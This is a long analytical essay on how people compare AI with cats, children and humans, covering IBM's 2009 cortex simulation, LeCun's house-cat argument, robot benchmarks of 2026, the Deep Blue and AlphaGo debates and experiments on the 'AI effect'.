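Moravec asked how much computing it would take to do a brain's job, while IBM's researchers tried to copy the brain's parts. In November 2009, they presented a simulation of about a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, at a supercomputing conference in Portland, Oregon. *The cat is out of the bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009) reported that the simulation exceeded the scale of a cat's cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* (Vu, 2009) announced that it had won one of the most prestigious awards in supercomputing.

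Dharmendra Modha, who led the project, gave more exact figures on his website (Modha, 2009). The largest model had 1.62 billion neurons and 8.61 trillion synapses and ran on a machine with 147,456 processors. Simulating one second of brain activity took 83 seconds by one of his figures and up to 17 minutes by another, although Vu described the simulation as "near real-time".

In one demonstration, the researchers gave the model a stimulus shaped like the IBM logo and watched the activity spread through the layers of simulated cortex. The pattern resembled recordings from real brains. In other runs, the model alternated between active and quiet periods, as a brain does in sleep. Modha pointed out that the model was not learning the logo, and that "the cat (-scale simulation) does not chase the rat".

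He had told reporters much the same before the announcement. The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009) quotes him as saying that the simulation was "not as powerful as a cat's brain in terms of function". According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), he corrected every journalist who called it a cat brain. Discover still reported that the simulation "packs more brainpower than a cat".

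Henry Markram, who led a rival simulation project in Switzerland called Blue Brain, wrote a furious letter to IBM's chief technology officer and sent copies to reporters. In the letter, which jbenet (2012) posted online in full, he called the work "a hoax and a PR stunt" and said it was not even close to the complexity of an ant's brain.

Markram's main technical complaint was that IBM had used point neurons. A real neuron has long branches that collect signals from thousands of synapses. Ion channels, which are tiny gates in its membrane, affect how those signals combine on the way to the cell body. A point neuron has no branches and takes up no space. In the simplest kind, the whole cell has a single voltage V that follows τ dV/dt = −V + I, where I is the total incoming signal and τ determines how quickly the voltage leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V drops back.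 IBM's neurons were slightly more complex, since they could adapt their firing rate and their synapses could change strength. Markram's model divided each neuron into hundreds of compartments.

Markram was right that IBM had nothing like a cat's brain, but its use of point neurons may not have been the biggest problem. IEEE Spectrum observed in 2009 that nobody had simulated even a fruit fly's reaction to sugar water. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues came close in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), and they also used point neurons. Their model had about 125,000, while IBM's had roughly 13,000 times as many. When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond to taste and start the fly feeding.

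The fly model had the wiring of an actual fly's brain, which other scientists had mapped connection by connection. IBM's model got its wiring from statistics about which kinds of cell in a cat's cortex tend to connect to which, so even with the right number of connections, it did not reproduce the ones between individual cells in a real cat. Much of what an animal knows presumably lies in the particular connections and their strengths, which a count of synapses leaves out.

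Markram's model had a similar gap. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, an excerpt from a book by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, points out that Blue Brain connected its elaborate neurons by chance, where their branches touched. Seung also complained that Markram had no clear criterion for success, so nobody could tell whether he was making progress. Even the correct wiring is not enough without a good model of the cells. Biologists had long known the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, but when Seung wrote, nobody had come close to simulating its whole nervous system.

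Neither simulation could have behaved like a cat, so observers had no behaviour to compare with a cat's. Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* notes that neither had senses or any way to move, and that both lacked the cerebellum, which organises movement, and the amygdala, which is involved in emotion. Their activity looked more like sleep or epilepsy than anything a waking cat does.

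Counting parts is ambiguous even as a measure of size. Three years later, Modha (2012) reported a simulation with 40 times as many neurons as the cat-scale model (65 billion) but less than twice as many synapses (16 trillion). An observer counting neurons would have seen far more progress than one counting synapses. Estimates of the computing power required differ even more. Modha predicted that a near-real-time simulation at human scale might become possible in 2019, on a machine performing a billion billion operations a second, which is 10,000 times Moravec's figure for matching human behaviour.

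The prize was still justified, because the Gordon Bell Prize rewards advances in high-performance computing, and the team had spread an enormous calculation over all those processors so evenly that their workloads differed by only 0.3%. Some observers mistook this milestone in supercomputing for one in intelligence.

### LeCun's house cat

In Dubai in February 2024, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared a cat's synapses with a language model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) quotes him as saying that a house cat has about 800 million neurons with about 2,000 synapses each, which makes 1.6 trillion synapses. GPT-4 reportedly consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in all. "So maybe we are at the size of a cat," LeCun said, and asked why the systems were not as smart as one. A cat remembers,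 understands the physical world and plans complex actions. He concluded that AI was missing "something conceptually big".

LeCun's argument is better than that of the 2009 headline writers, who took a matching number of parts as a sign of matching ability. He cited the missing ability as proof that the number of parts is not enough. But his argument still depends on the numbers matching, and it is not clear that they do. IBM's simulations used between 5,485 and 10,000 synapses per neuron. At those rates, a cat's 800 million neurons would have 4.4 to 8 trillion synapses, well above GPT-4's parameter count.

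Another difficulty, raised by the linguist Mark Liberman on Language Log, is that a synapse, together with the cells it joins, is a much more complicated system than one parameter. If he is right that this complexity probably matters, language models in 2024 may have been less capable than cats partly because they were smaller, and the comparison would not show that a concept was missing. Some of his readers made the opposite point, that much of a cat's brain is used for seeing, hearing and moving a body, while a language model can devote all its parameters to language.

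LeCun has other reasons that do not depend on counting, which he gave in Paris in July 2026 and which The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* sets out. A language model learns by predicting the next word, which works because it can give every word in its vocabulary a probability. But in video, nobody can predict every detail that will come into view as a camera pans across a room, and a system that tries to predict each pixel produces a blurry average. When a bottle falls, a person knows roughly what will happen but not where each drop will land. LeCun therefore wants machines to learn a simplified representation of a scene and predict within that representation, ignoring details nobody could foresee. He calls this approach joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), and he calls a system that can predict the results of its actions a world model.

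He also argues from quantities of data. All the text on the internet comes to about 100 trillion bytes, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has already taken in about as much through the eyes, or about 1.6 million bytes a second if the child is awake twelve hours a day.

If a kitten's eyes deliver data as fast as a child's and it is awake for ten hours a day, then by the same calculation it has taken in only about a tenth as much data by six months as there is text on the internet. It can already stalk and pounce at that age, so the amount of data can't be what puts the cat ahead. Perhaps video teaches things that text does not, as LeCun believes. Or perhaps evolution has built in much of the cat's competence, in which case watching more video might not be enough for a machine either.

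Some evidence supports his approach. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reproduces a summary of V-JEPA 2, a model that his group at Meta published in 2025. After training on more than a million hours of internet video and less than 62 hours of robot recordings, the model could direct robot arms to pick up and place objects in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. The result is impressive, though a million hours is nearly sixty times as long as a four-year-old has been awake.

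By 2025, the house cat had become a common comparison for playing down AI. That year, Brodsky suggested in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, published on IBM's website, that a reader's cat might be smarter than ChatGPT.

In November 2025 LeCun told Meta he was leaving, and he then founded a company to build world models. He named it AMI, for advanced machine intelligence, a term he had preferred to "artificial general intelligence" because he considers human intelligence quite specialised. The company raised over $1 billion. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 he described current systems as "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". He added that within five years people might, at the very best, be convinced they were on a good path to human intelligence.

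In Paris that July, he still said that no machine could do what a house cat can. But he also cited the lack of domestic robots and of cars that could drive themselves anywhere. A cat can't clear a table or drive either. He had changed his standard from what cats do to what people want machines to do, but his conclusion was the same.

### What happens when machines take animal tests

Tests designed for animals can replace the argument about cats. The Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition, put AI agents into a simulated three-dimensional arena where they had to find food. Its organisers adapted the tasks from experiments on animals. In a detour task, the agent had to move away from visible food to get around a barrier. In an object permanence task, the food rolled out of sight and the agent had to keep looking for it. Entrants knew what kinds of objects would appear but not what the tests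 were, so they could not train for the tests directly. The best entry passed fewer than half of the tests.

Children can operate the arena, although cats cannot. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 of the agents on some of the tests. The two groups did about equally well on simple navigation, but the children were much better at detours and at keeping track of hidden food. Both groups did badly at using tools.

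Those agents had learned by trial and error in the arena. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024), Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues let language models with no such training, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, steer an agent there. The models could complete some of the tasks, and their results were close enough to those of the 2019 entrants for a meaningful comparison, but children still beat them. That supported LeCun at the time, although these models are now two years old.

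Few people who cite the cat's understanding of the physical world mention how cats do on tests of it. In *Domestic cats (Felis catus) do not show causal understanding in a string-pulling task*, Whitt, Douglas and colleagues (2009) put food out of reach of fifteen cats and tied a string to the food. All of them learned to pull the string. When the researchers laid two strings side by side and tied food to only one, no cat consistently chose the right one. With two crossed strings, one cat consistently chose the wrong one and the rest did no better than chance.

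*GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes Ember-0, a benchmark of 16 tasks for real two-armed robots. One task looks rather like the string test given to cats, as the robot has to pull a towel towards itself to get a soft toy that is out of reach. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI language model, did markedly better on this task than its predecessor. This doesn't put the model ahead of a cat, because pulling one towel is closer to pulling a single string, which every cat managed, than to choosing between two strings.

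### Robots in late 2026

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts across the whole Ember-0 benchmark, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, two tasks no AI had completed there before. Earlier models had failed the T-shirt task in all 143 valid attempts.

In a more demanding test, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave language models control of a whole simulated humanoid body with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, and the runner-up, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in 43.

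Results varied widely by task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. It also walked to its goal every time, as did every other model. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. This pattern is consistent with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines.

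Language models have improved very quickly at controlling robots. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm shortly after the model's release in September and got a very good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge on the fifth try. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that by late November, language models held the top two places in an index that combines many robot benchmarks, ahead of every system built specifically to control robots. The index showed a more than ninefold gain in relative capability in three months, after a 2.4-fold gain in the previous year. Playground adds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

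*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and packed them into containers in the order the line needed, while a second DeepMind model kept track of the overall job. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, or about one failure in 25 attempts. Google did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the robot worked, so it's hard to say how near it is to being useful.

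These results are enough to reject LeCun's description "completely helpless". A system that can water plants in a room it has never seen, even some of the time, is not helpless in the physical world. The systems that improved fastest in the autumn of 2026 were also language models, which he calls a dead end. He could fairly reply that a dead-end approach can make a lot of progress before it stalls. The results do not show that language models will match a cat's intelligence, or that they would do so sooner than world models.

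They also don't show how the machines compare with a cat now, because nobody chose the tasks with cats in mind. A cat could easily walk across a room but would fail the other nine humanoid tasks. But none of the tests requires a robot to chase something that is trying to escape, or to land on a narrow ledge it has never seen before.

A model's performance also depends on how it connects to the robot. Anthropic tested models that predate GPT-6 Astra and found that they mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot. Part of the score was therefore due to the harness, the software that determines what a model sees, remembers and can do. Similarly, a cat's spinal cord handles much of the detail of walking, but people rarely take this into account when they credit a cat with intelligence.

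### Anthropofabulation

Such comparisons can go wrong through anthropofabulation, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner defines in *Morgan's Canon, meet Hume's Dictum* (2013) as judging other minds by an exaggerated picture of human performance. Buckner was writing about research on animals. Sceptics denied, for instance, that chimpanzees understand what others see, because the chimpanzees might only be responding to cues such as the direction of someone's gaze. But people rely on such cues too, so the sceptics were comparing the chimpanzees' actual performance with an idealised account of human performance.

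Buckner later extended the argument to AI in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2023), where he considers the complaint that neural networks need millions of examples while a child can learn from a few. In this comparison, each object a child meets is one example, although the child sees it from many angles over many seconds. LeCun's figure of 100 trillion bytes avoids this error because it includes everything that reaches the child's eyes.

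LeCun's claim about cats is more open to challenge. He credits cats with planning and some reasoning, and compares them with language models at their worst. The string experiments with cats suggest that he overrates the animals, at least in their grasp of cause and effect. His comparison has the same effect as anthropofabulation, although the inflated standard is a cat rather than a human. Cats may be very good at moving through the world without having the general understanding of it that people read into their behaviour. If so, a machine could match what a cat does before it has the understanding LeCun has in mind.

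Anthropofabulation is less obvious in the IBM case, but it may help explain why "cat-scale" sounded like an achievement in intelligence. The simulation covered the cortex and the thalamus, which relays signals to it, and left out the parts of the brain that organise movement. People tend to associate the cortex with deliberate thought, and to think deliberate thought is most of what they do, so they could easily take a large simulated cortex for most of a mind. Yet much of what is impressive about a cat, and much of what people do all day, also depends on the parts IBM left out.

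The same caution applies to the laundry. People who had to control the same three-fingered hands by writing code, with only the head camera to see by and five practice runs, would be a fairer human baseline than a person with two good hands and years of practice. If they also left the washing machine empty, the robot's failure would be better evidence about its body and controls than about the model's grasp of the physical world.

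## Chess, Go and the redefinition of intelligence after a win

Chess and Go provide a ready-made test for comparing machines with people, whereas observers who compare a machine with a cat have to choose their own. Both players follow the same rules, and nobody disputes who won. People also published their views on what a machine's victory would mean, in some cases decades before it happened. Readers can compare those expectations with what the same people and others said afterwards, and ask whether those who changed their minds had good reasons.

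### What people expected of a chess champion

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He and Allen Newell published the forecast in 1958. Simon hoped to achieve this by imitating grandmasters, who look closely at a few promising moves and ignore the rest, and he helped design a program that tried to do so. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, thirty years later than Simon had forecast, and it relied mostly on speed, examining about 200 million positions a second.

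In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter speculated that only a program with general intelligence could beat everyone at chess. Such a program might exist one day, he thought, but it would be as temperamental as a person and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. He reasoned that real intelligence depends on being able to step outside a system and see it as a whole, and that nobody could confine a program with that ability to chess. He warned that he might change his mind as AI developed.

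Douglas Hofstadter changed his mind about chess before any machine had beaten a world champion in a match. In February 1996 Deep Blue won its first game against Garry Kasparov but lost the match, and The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows* collected experts' reactions. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," Hofstadter said. "Now, I realize it doesn't." The progress of chess programs over the previous decade had persuaded him. In 1979 he had ranked chess with composing music and writing literature, but by 1996 he thought that music and literature, unlike chess, require a soul.

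Kasparov was more impressed. In that first game Deep Blue had pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily take it, and in Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* he called this "a wonderful and extremely human move" and his first glimpse of artificial intelligence. Simon also said that the machine was thinking. Its software recognised and discarded useless lines of play, and he had always considered such selectivity part of thought, though he admitted he had not foreseen how much brute force would contribute. The philosopher John Searle disagreed. Every chess position has a best move, he said, so a machine that finds good moves better than people do is no more important than a pocket calculator. He thought that human intelligence requires consciousness, and asked whether the computer worried about its next move.

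In the rematch of May 1997, Deep Blue beat Kasparov with two wins, one loss and three draws. The score was level until the last game, when Kasparov played his opening moves in the wrong order. If he had remembered the order, the milestone might well have come later, even though Deep Blue would have been just as strong.

The columnist Charles Krauthammer was more struck by the second game. In the Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997), he wrote that Kasparov had steered the game into a closed position, where there was little to calculate and computers usually played aimlessly. Deep Blue gradually restricted him and won, and grandmasters said they would have taken its play for a great human's. Krauthammer concluded that it had passed the Turing test, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person, though "for chess only". He thought a more general intelligence might take decades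 of further advances in computer power, and self-awareness perhaps a few centuries.

Passing the Turing test "for chess only" leaves out most of the test. Turing's questioner can bring up any subject, so a machine needs breadth to pass, and Deep Blue had none. Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after the first match, pointed out that it could not answer even elementary questions about chess, such as "What is checkmate?" or whether a bishop on a black square will ever be on a white one. It could only produce an extraordinarily good next move.

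In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), the computer scientist Drew McDermott also attributed Deep Blue's lack of intelligence to its narrowness. A year earlier, he had told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. He rejected the more popular argument that Deep Blue was unintelligent because it searched "blindly". He argued that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into parts that are not themselves intelligent, and that a neuron in a grandmaster's brain is no more insightful than a step in Deep Blue's search. If a grandmaster unconsciously compared each position with 10,000 he had studied, people would call it insight because the right one "just occurs" to him, but they would see a computer doing the same thing as laboriously checking all 10,000.

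Hofstadter and McDermott both compared chess-playing machines to aeroplanes but drew opposite conclusions. Hofstadter said that a program can bypass deep thinking in chess "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". McDermott wrote that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane really flies because it doesn't flap. Hofstadter treated thinking as the flapping, which is one way of getting a result, while McDermott treated it as the flying. They hardly disagreed about what the machine could do. Much of their dispute was about the word "thinking", so more games of chess could not have settled it.

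### Go as the next test

After the 1996 match, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo asked what "the new arbitrary measure" would be. He suggested Go, or filling in a tax form without getting an audit. Go soon became the favourite, and there were good technical reasons to think it was harder.

The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), published two months after Kasparov's defeat, compared how much searching a computer would have to do in chess and in Go. A chess player has about 35 legal moves on an average turn, and a Go player about 200. Looking four moves ahead, there are 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, possible sequences in chess and 200⁴, or 1.6 billion, in Go. Programmers had ways of discarding most of them, so a chess program looking fourteen moves ahead might have only 50 or 60 billion positions left to consider, which would take about five minutes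 at Deep Blue's speed. The same search in Go would leave ten thousand trillion positions, and a single move would take a year and a half at the same speed.

A faster computer would not have been enough for Go, because a program must also judge who is ahead at the end of its search. In chess a rough formula works, with a pawn worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, plus adjustments for where the pieces stand. In Go all the stones are alike, and one new stone can give a large territory to the other side. Experts look at a group of stones and sense whether it is "alive" or "dead". David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest programs, had given it about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic ideas, but a reasonably intelligent beginner could still beat any program after a few months' practice. He said that brute force was useless for Go and that a program would have to "play smart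 like a person".

The astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut said it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, or even longer. The newspaper added that such a win would be a sign that artificial intelligence was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing".

Wikipedia's *Computer Go* records that DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in all five games of a match in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol by four games to one, losing only the fourth. This was less than nineteen years after Hut suggested it could take a century. Chess had taken four times as long as Simon expected. Simon and the Go programmers of 1997 had both assumed that a champion program would have to play rather like a person, which Simon thought was nearly within reach and the Go programmers thought was very remote.

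The Go programmers were right about brute force. DeepMind trained one neural network to suggest promising moves, first on records of strong human play and then through games against itself, and another to estimate which side was winning. AlphaGo then searched ahead mainly along the suggested moves. The networks' judgments were much closer to a human player's sense of the board than Deep Blue's formulas were. ChessBase's *Forget chess* had quoted the computer designer Danny Hillis, who hoped Go would be the "fruit fly for studying intuition", and replied that a number-crunching solution was far more likely to come first. AlphaGo combined the two, acquiring something like intuition by crunching an enormous quantity of numbers.

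People overestimated how many other abilities a machine would need before it could recognise subtle patterns on a Go board. AlphaGo could recognise them, but it could do nothing except play Go.

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) recounts that DeepMind's researchers described Go as among "the most challenging of domains", and that the psychologist Gary Marcus disputed this. Marcus noted that people find charades easier than Go, but that charades requires acting, language and an understanding of other minds, and no AI of the time could play it.

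Other responses were vaguer. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) quotes the Stanford psychologist Benoît Monin, who heard people say with each new advance that the machine's ability was "just mimicry and pattern matching". In 1997, The New York Times had listed recognizing subtle patterns among the main reasons Go was so hard for a computer, and had called the intuition that goes with it a hallmark of human intelligence. The two statements came from different people, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves, but pattern recognition had gone from a main difficulty for computers to a reason for dismissing what they could do.

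### The first-step fallacy

Krauthammer feared that people would one day share the planet with "logic monsters descended distantly from Deep Blue". This prediction risks what the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called the first-step fallacy, a term that another philosopher, Hubert Dreyfus, took up in his criticism of AI. Dreyfus defined it, in a passage Mitchell quotes, as the claim that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" towards AI from the start, so that even a trivial improvement to a program counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

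A monkey that climbs a tree gets a few metres closer to the moon, and a taller tree would bring it closer still. Anyone who measured only the distance would see steady progress, but getting better at climbing trees doesn't help with building a rocket. Similarly, faster chips and more chess knowledge would have made Deep Blue a stronger player, but no amount of either would have enabled it to explain checkmate.

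The first-step fallacy is a bad inference, but its conclusion can still be true. Mitchell gives three examples of systems that people hailed as steps towards general AI: Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and GPT-3. Grouping them was reasonable in 2021, but GPT-3 no longer belongs on the list, because the language models that proved theorems and tied knots in 2026 came out of the same line of work. Developers train a network to predict text, make it larger and then train it further by trial and error. This approach has certainly produced systems far more capable than GPT-3, though researchers still argue about whether it can lead to human-level AI.

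AlphaGo is an intermediate case between Deep Blue and GPT-3. A better version of it would still only have played Go, but its methods were general. Neural networks had already transformed computer vision when it beat Lee, and learning by trial and error later became a standard part of training language models. An observer in 2016 could have asked which parts of AlphaGo other projects might reuse. Little of Deep Blue could be reused, since its designers had built so much of it around chess. An observer can also ask whether more of the same effort brings abilities that nobody deliberately built in, as it did with GPT-3 but not with AlphaGo.

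Krauthammer expected general intelligence to arrive after decades of faster computers. Twenty-nine years later, that seems a fairly good guess, since faster computers did matter a great deal. But he based it on the second game against Kasparov, which had very little to do with what followed.

### Telling a correction from an evasion

Hofstadter's 1979 claim amounted to a rule that anything able to beat everyone at chess has general intelligence. Deep Blue showed that the rule was false, because it beat the best player in the world but plainly lacked general intelligence and couldn't explain what checkmate was. It is fair to lower one's estimate of a task when a machine does it without the general ability that people thought it required.

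After any win, anyone can say that the old criterion for intelligence was wrong. Two questions help to separate a correction from an excuse: whether the person said beforehand what a win would mean, and whether the reasons for the new criterion would have been just as good if the machine had lost.

McDermott does well on the second question, because breadth matters to intelligence whoever wins at chess, and other people can check whether a machine has it. Searle does well on the first. He had long argued that a machine's behaviour alone doesn't show that it has a mind, so he didn't need to change his standard after the chess win. But no game could have counted for or against his view. His remark about best moves applies to Go as well, so he had in effect dismissed AlphaGo's win twenty years before it happened. His standard may be the right one for deciding whether a machine has a mind, but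 it doesn't help us judge how fast AI is progressing.

Davis's argument is weaker. He accepted that events had disproved Hofstadter's forecast, but argued that in a deeper sense the 1996 match had proved Hofstadter right, because Kasparov won by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak. He wrote that the essential point about the power of abstraction would remain even if a later program overcame this. But if Kasparov's victory was evidence for that power, his defeat fifteen months later was evidence against it, at least in chess. Davis may well be right about abstraction outside chess, but then neither match is much evidence either way.

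Hofstadter is the most interesting case because he had named music as a criterion, and given a reason for it, before computers won at chess. In his 1979 list of speculations, he said that a program would write beautiful music, but not soon, because music is a language of emotions and the program would first need emotions as complex as ours. However, he could have given a similar defense of chess in 1979. He had grouped chess with music among the activities that need a whole mind, and being wrong about chess was a reason to trust his judgment less about the others.

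He accepted some of this. In a January 2007 interview, he said he would not have predicted that a rather boring kind of chess program would beat the world champion, and that technology was moving a little faster than he would have thought. He still saw no intelligence in the program.

The new standard has since run into the same problem as the old one. In 2023 Simmons listed composing music and writing wedding vows among the things that algorithms did. If a program without emotions can write moving music, Hofstadter's rule about music fails just as his rule about chess did. In 1996 he spoke of music or literature "at an artistic level", but he did not say who would judge this or how, so it's hard to tell whether machines have reached it. The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* reports a similar proposal by the AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord, who held that the true test of a computer's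 intelligence was the ability to create, for example by writing fiction. A proposal of this kind needs a threshold set before machines can meet it, or people will repeat the argument they had over chess.

People who think highly of a machine can also change their criteria for intelligence after it wins. Simon had expected selective search to win at chess. When Deep Blue won mainly through speed, he still called it thinking and said that the machine merely combined speed and selectivity in a different ratio from people. He had never said which ratios would count as thinking, so it's hard to see what kind of chess champion could have failed his test.

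People also stop citing some abilities in the debate about intelligence without giving a reason. In *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, van Gelder (1997) observed that people lose to arcade games and pocket chess machines thousands of times a day and are so used to it that they no longer notice.

An observer can pass the two questions and still be wrong about what is coming, because the questions only test whether someone is reasoning honestly about a milestone. The New York Times had stated its criterion for Go in advance, and in 2016 there was a fair case for dropping it, since AlphaGo had won without any general ability. Yet an observer who stubbornly kept it, and announced in March 2016 that AI was beginning to rival human intelligence, would have been vindicated to a surprising degree within ten years.

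### Experiments on the AI effect

A few quotations from experts can't show how people in general react. Monin and his colleague Erik Santoro began studying these reactions while AlphaGo was beating the top Go players. They had noticed that conversations about such milestones turned to what AI could not yet do, "as if we wanted to reassure ourselves that nothing had really changed", Santoro said. In 2023 they published five studies with 5,111 participants.

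They first listed twenty human attributes, ten they thought people share with AI and ten they thought were distinctive of people.

| Shared with AI | Distinctive of humans |
|---|---|
| Doing computations | Having culture |
| Using language | Holding beliefs |
| Implementing rules | Having a sense of humour |
| Forecasting the future | Being moral |
| Using logic | Being spiritual |
| Communicating | Having desires |
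| Recognising faces | Feeling happy |
| Remembering things | Feeling love |
| Sensing temperatures | Having a personality |
| Detecting sounds | Having relationships |

As a check on the sorting, 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were of each attribute. They put humans ahead on all twenty, by a little on the shared attributes and by a lot on the distinctive ones. In the main experiment, half of about 800 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the other half read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the twenty attributes is to being human. The people who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than the people who had read about trees did.

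Further studies tested whether any text that treats a non-human thing as humanlike might have this effect, and whether participants had guessed what the researchers wanted and obliged them. The effect held up, and in the last study, mentioning that AI was advancing was enough to produce it. In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin add that the participants took part in the months before ChatGPT made language models famous.

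Santoro and Monin named their result the AI effect, but it differs from what Pamela McCorduck and Rodney Brooks described. Santoro and Monin had predicted that people would also downgrade the attributes humans share with AI, but this did not happen. Readers who learned how good AI had become at logic did not rate logic as less essential to being human. Hofstadter did downgrade chess, so his reaction is closer to the one that did not appear in the experiments.

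The reaction they did find need not be defensive. Monin remarks that when people compared themselves with animals, they named language, reason and logic as the defining human traits. Those traits separate people from animals and trees, but no longer separate them so clearly from AI. A participant who reads "essential to being human" as roughly "what sets humans apart" would therefore answer differently after thinking about AI than after thinking about trees, without feeling threatened by either.

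The studies also measured what people consider essential to being human, which differs from how they judge AI's progress. Someone can decide that love is central to human life and still correctly estimate when machines will write better software than people. A direct test would be to ask people before a contest what a machine's win would show, and again after it wins.

Esade's *The invisible shift* describes research by Adam Waytz that looked at behaviour. Science and engineering students who read about AI taking jobs were more likely to stress their creativity on their résumés, and graphic designers who learned that automation threatened their work were more likely to choose courses in creative problem-solving than technical ones. These choices fit the AI effect, but they are also sensible responses to a changing job market.

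Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, did find the downgrading that Santoro and Monin had expected. They ran three experiments with a total of 920 Chinese participants. In the first, one group read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of "agency", the capacity to think and act. A second group read that robots were still primitive, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example, and a third read nothing. All three groups then rated seven abilities, including planning and thought, from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The averages were 4.65 for the first group, 5.20 for the second and 5.01 for the third. The first group's average was nearly half a standard deviation below the third's, a moderate effect. In the second experiment, ratings of the capacity to feel did not change.

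Xu and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier work to the choice of abilities. People have long thought of doing computations and detecting sounds as things machines do, so there was little room to rate them as less essential to humans, whereas machines have only recently begun to seem capable of thought. This is plausible, but their scale sets humans against robots. A participant who has just read that robots plan well may move towards the middle because planning now seems essential to robots too, without thinking it any less essential to people. The evidence for the proposed motive, a feeling that robots are blurring the line between themselves and humans, is also modest, since it accounted for about a fifth of the effect in the second experiment.

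Other findings don't fit the view that people defend the abilities they consider uniquely human. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, asked people about their own abilities to act and to feel before and after they saw a language model's responses. Afterwards the participants rated themselves higher on both abilities but considered both less uniquely human. If they had been responding defensively, they should have held on to feeling as something only humans have.

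Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found that a humanlike machine can lower people's view of one another. They showed 195 people a video of the humanoid robot Atlas either dancing or leaping over obstacles. Those who saw it dance attributed more of a mind to it and were more willing to support poor treatment of workers, such as replacing their meals with shakes or housing them in tiny capsule rooms. Their support averaged 3.04 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.64 in the other group. Kim and McGill argue that people mentally group a robot that seems to have feelings with humans. Because people still see less of a mind in the robot than in a person, this grouping lowers their idea of what people are like.

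A second study, with 451 people, supports this explanation. The dancing robot again led participants to see other people as less human, but the result reversed when the description added that the robot had infrared, ultraviolet and X-ray vision. The robot was then too unlike a person to be grouped with humans, and seemed to serve as a contrast instead. A later study found that intelligence without social and emotional skills did not produce the effect. Deep Blue, which searched 200 million chess positions a second, was both alien and unemotional, so on this evidence its win probably did not lead people to see each other as less human.

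## Experiments on inferring ability from easy and hard tasks

In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter guessed that only a program with general intelligence could beat everyone at chess. He was inferring a range of abilities from success at one hard task, an inference that often works when judging people. Researchers have since tested whether ordinary people reason about AI the same way, by showing them one or a few of a system's answers and asking what else it will get right.

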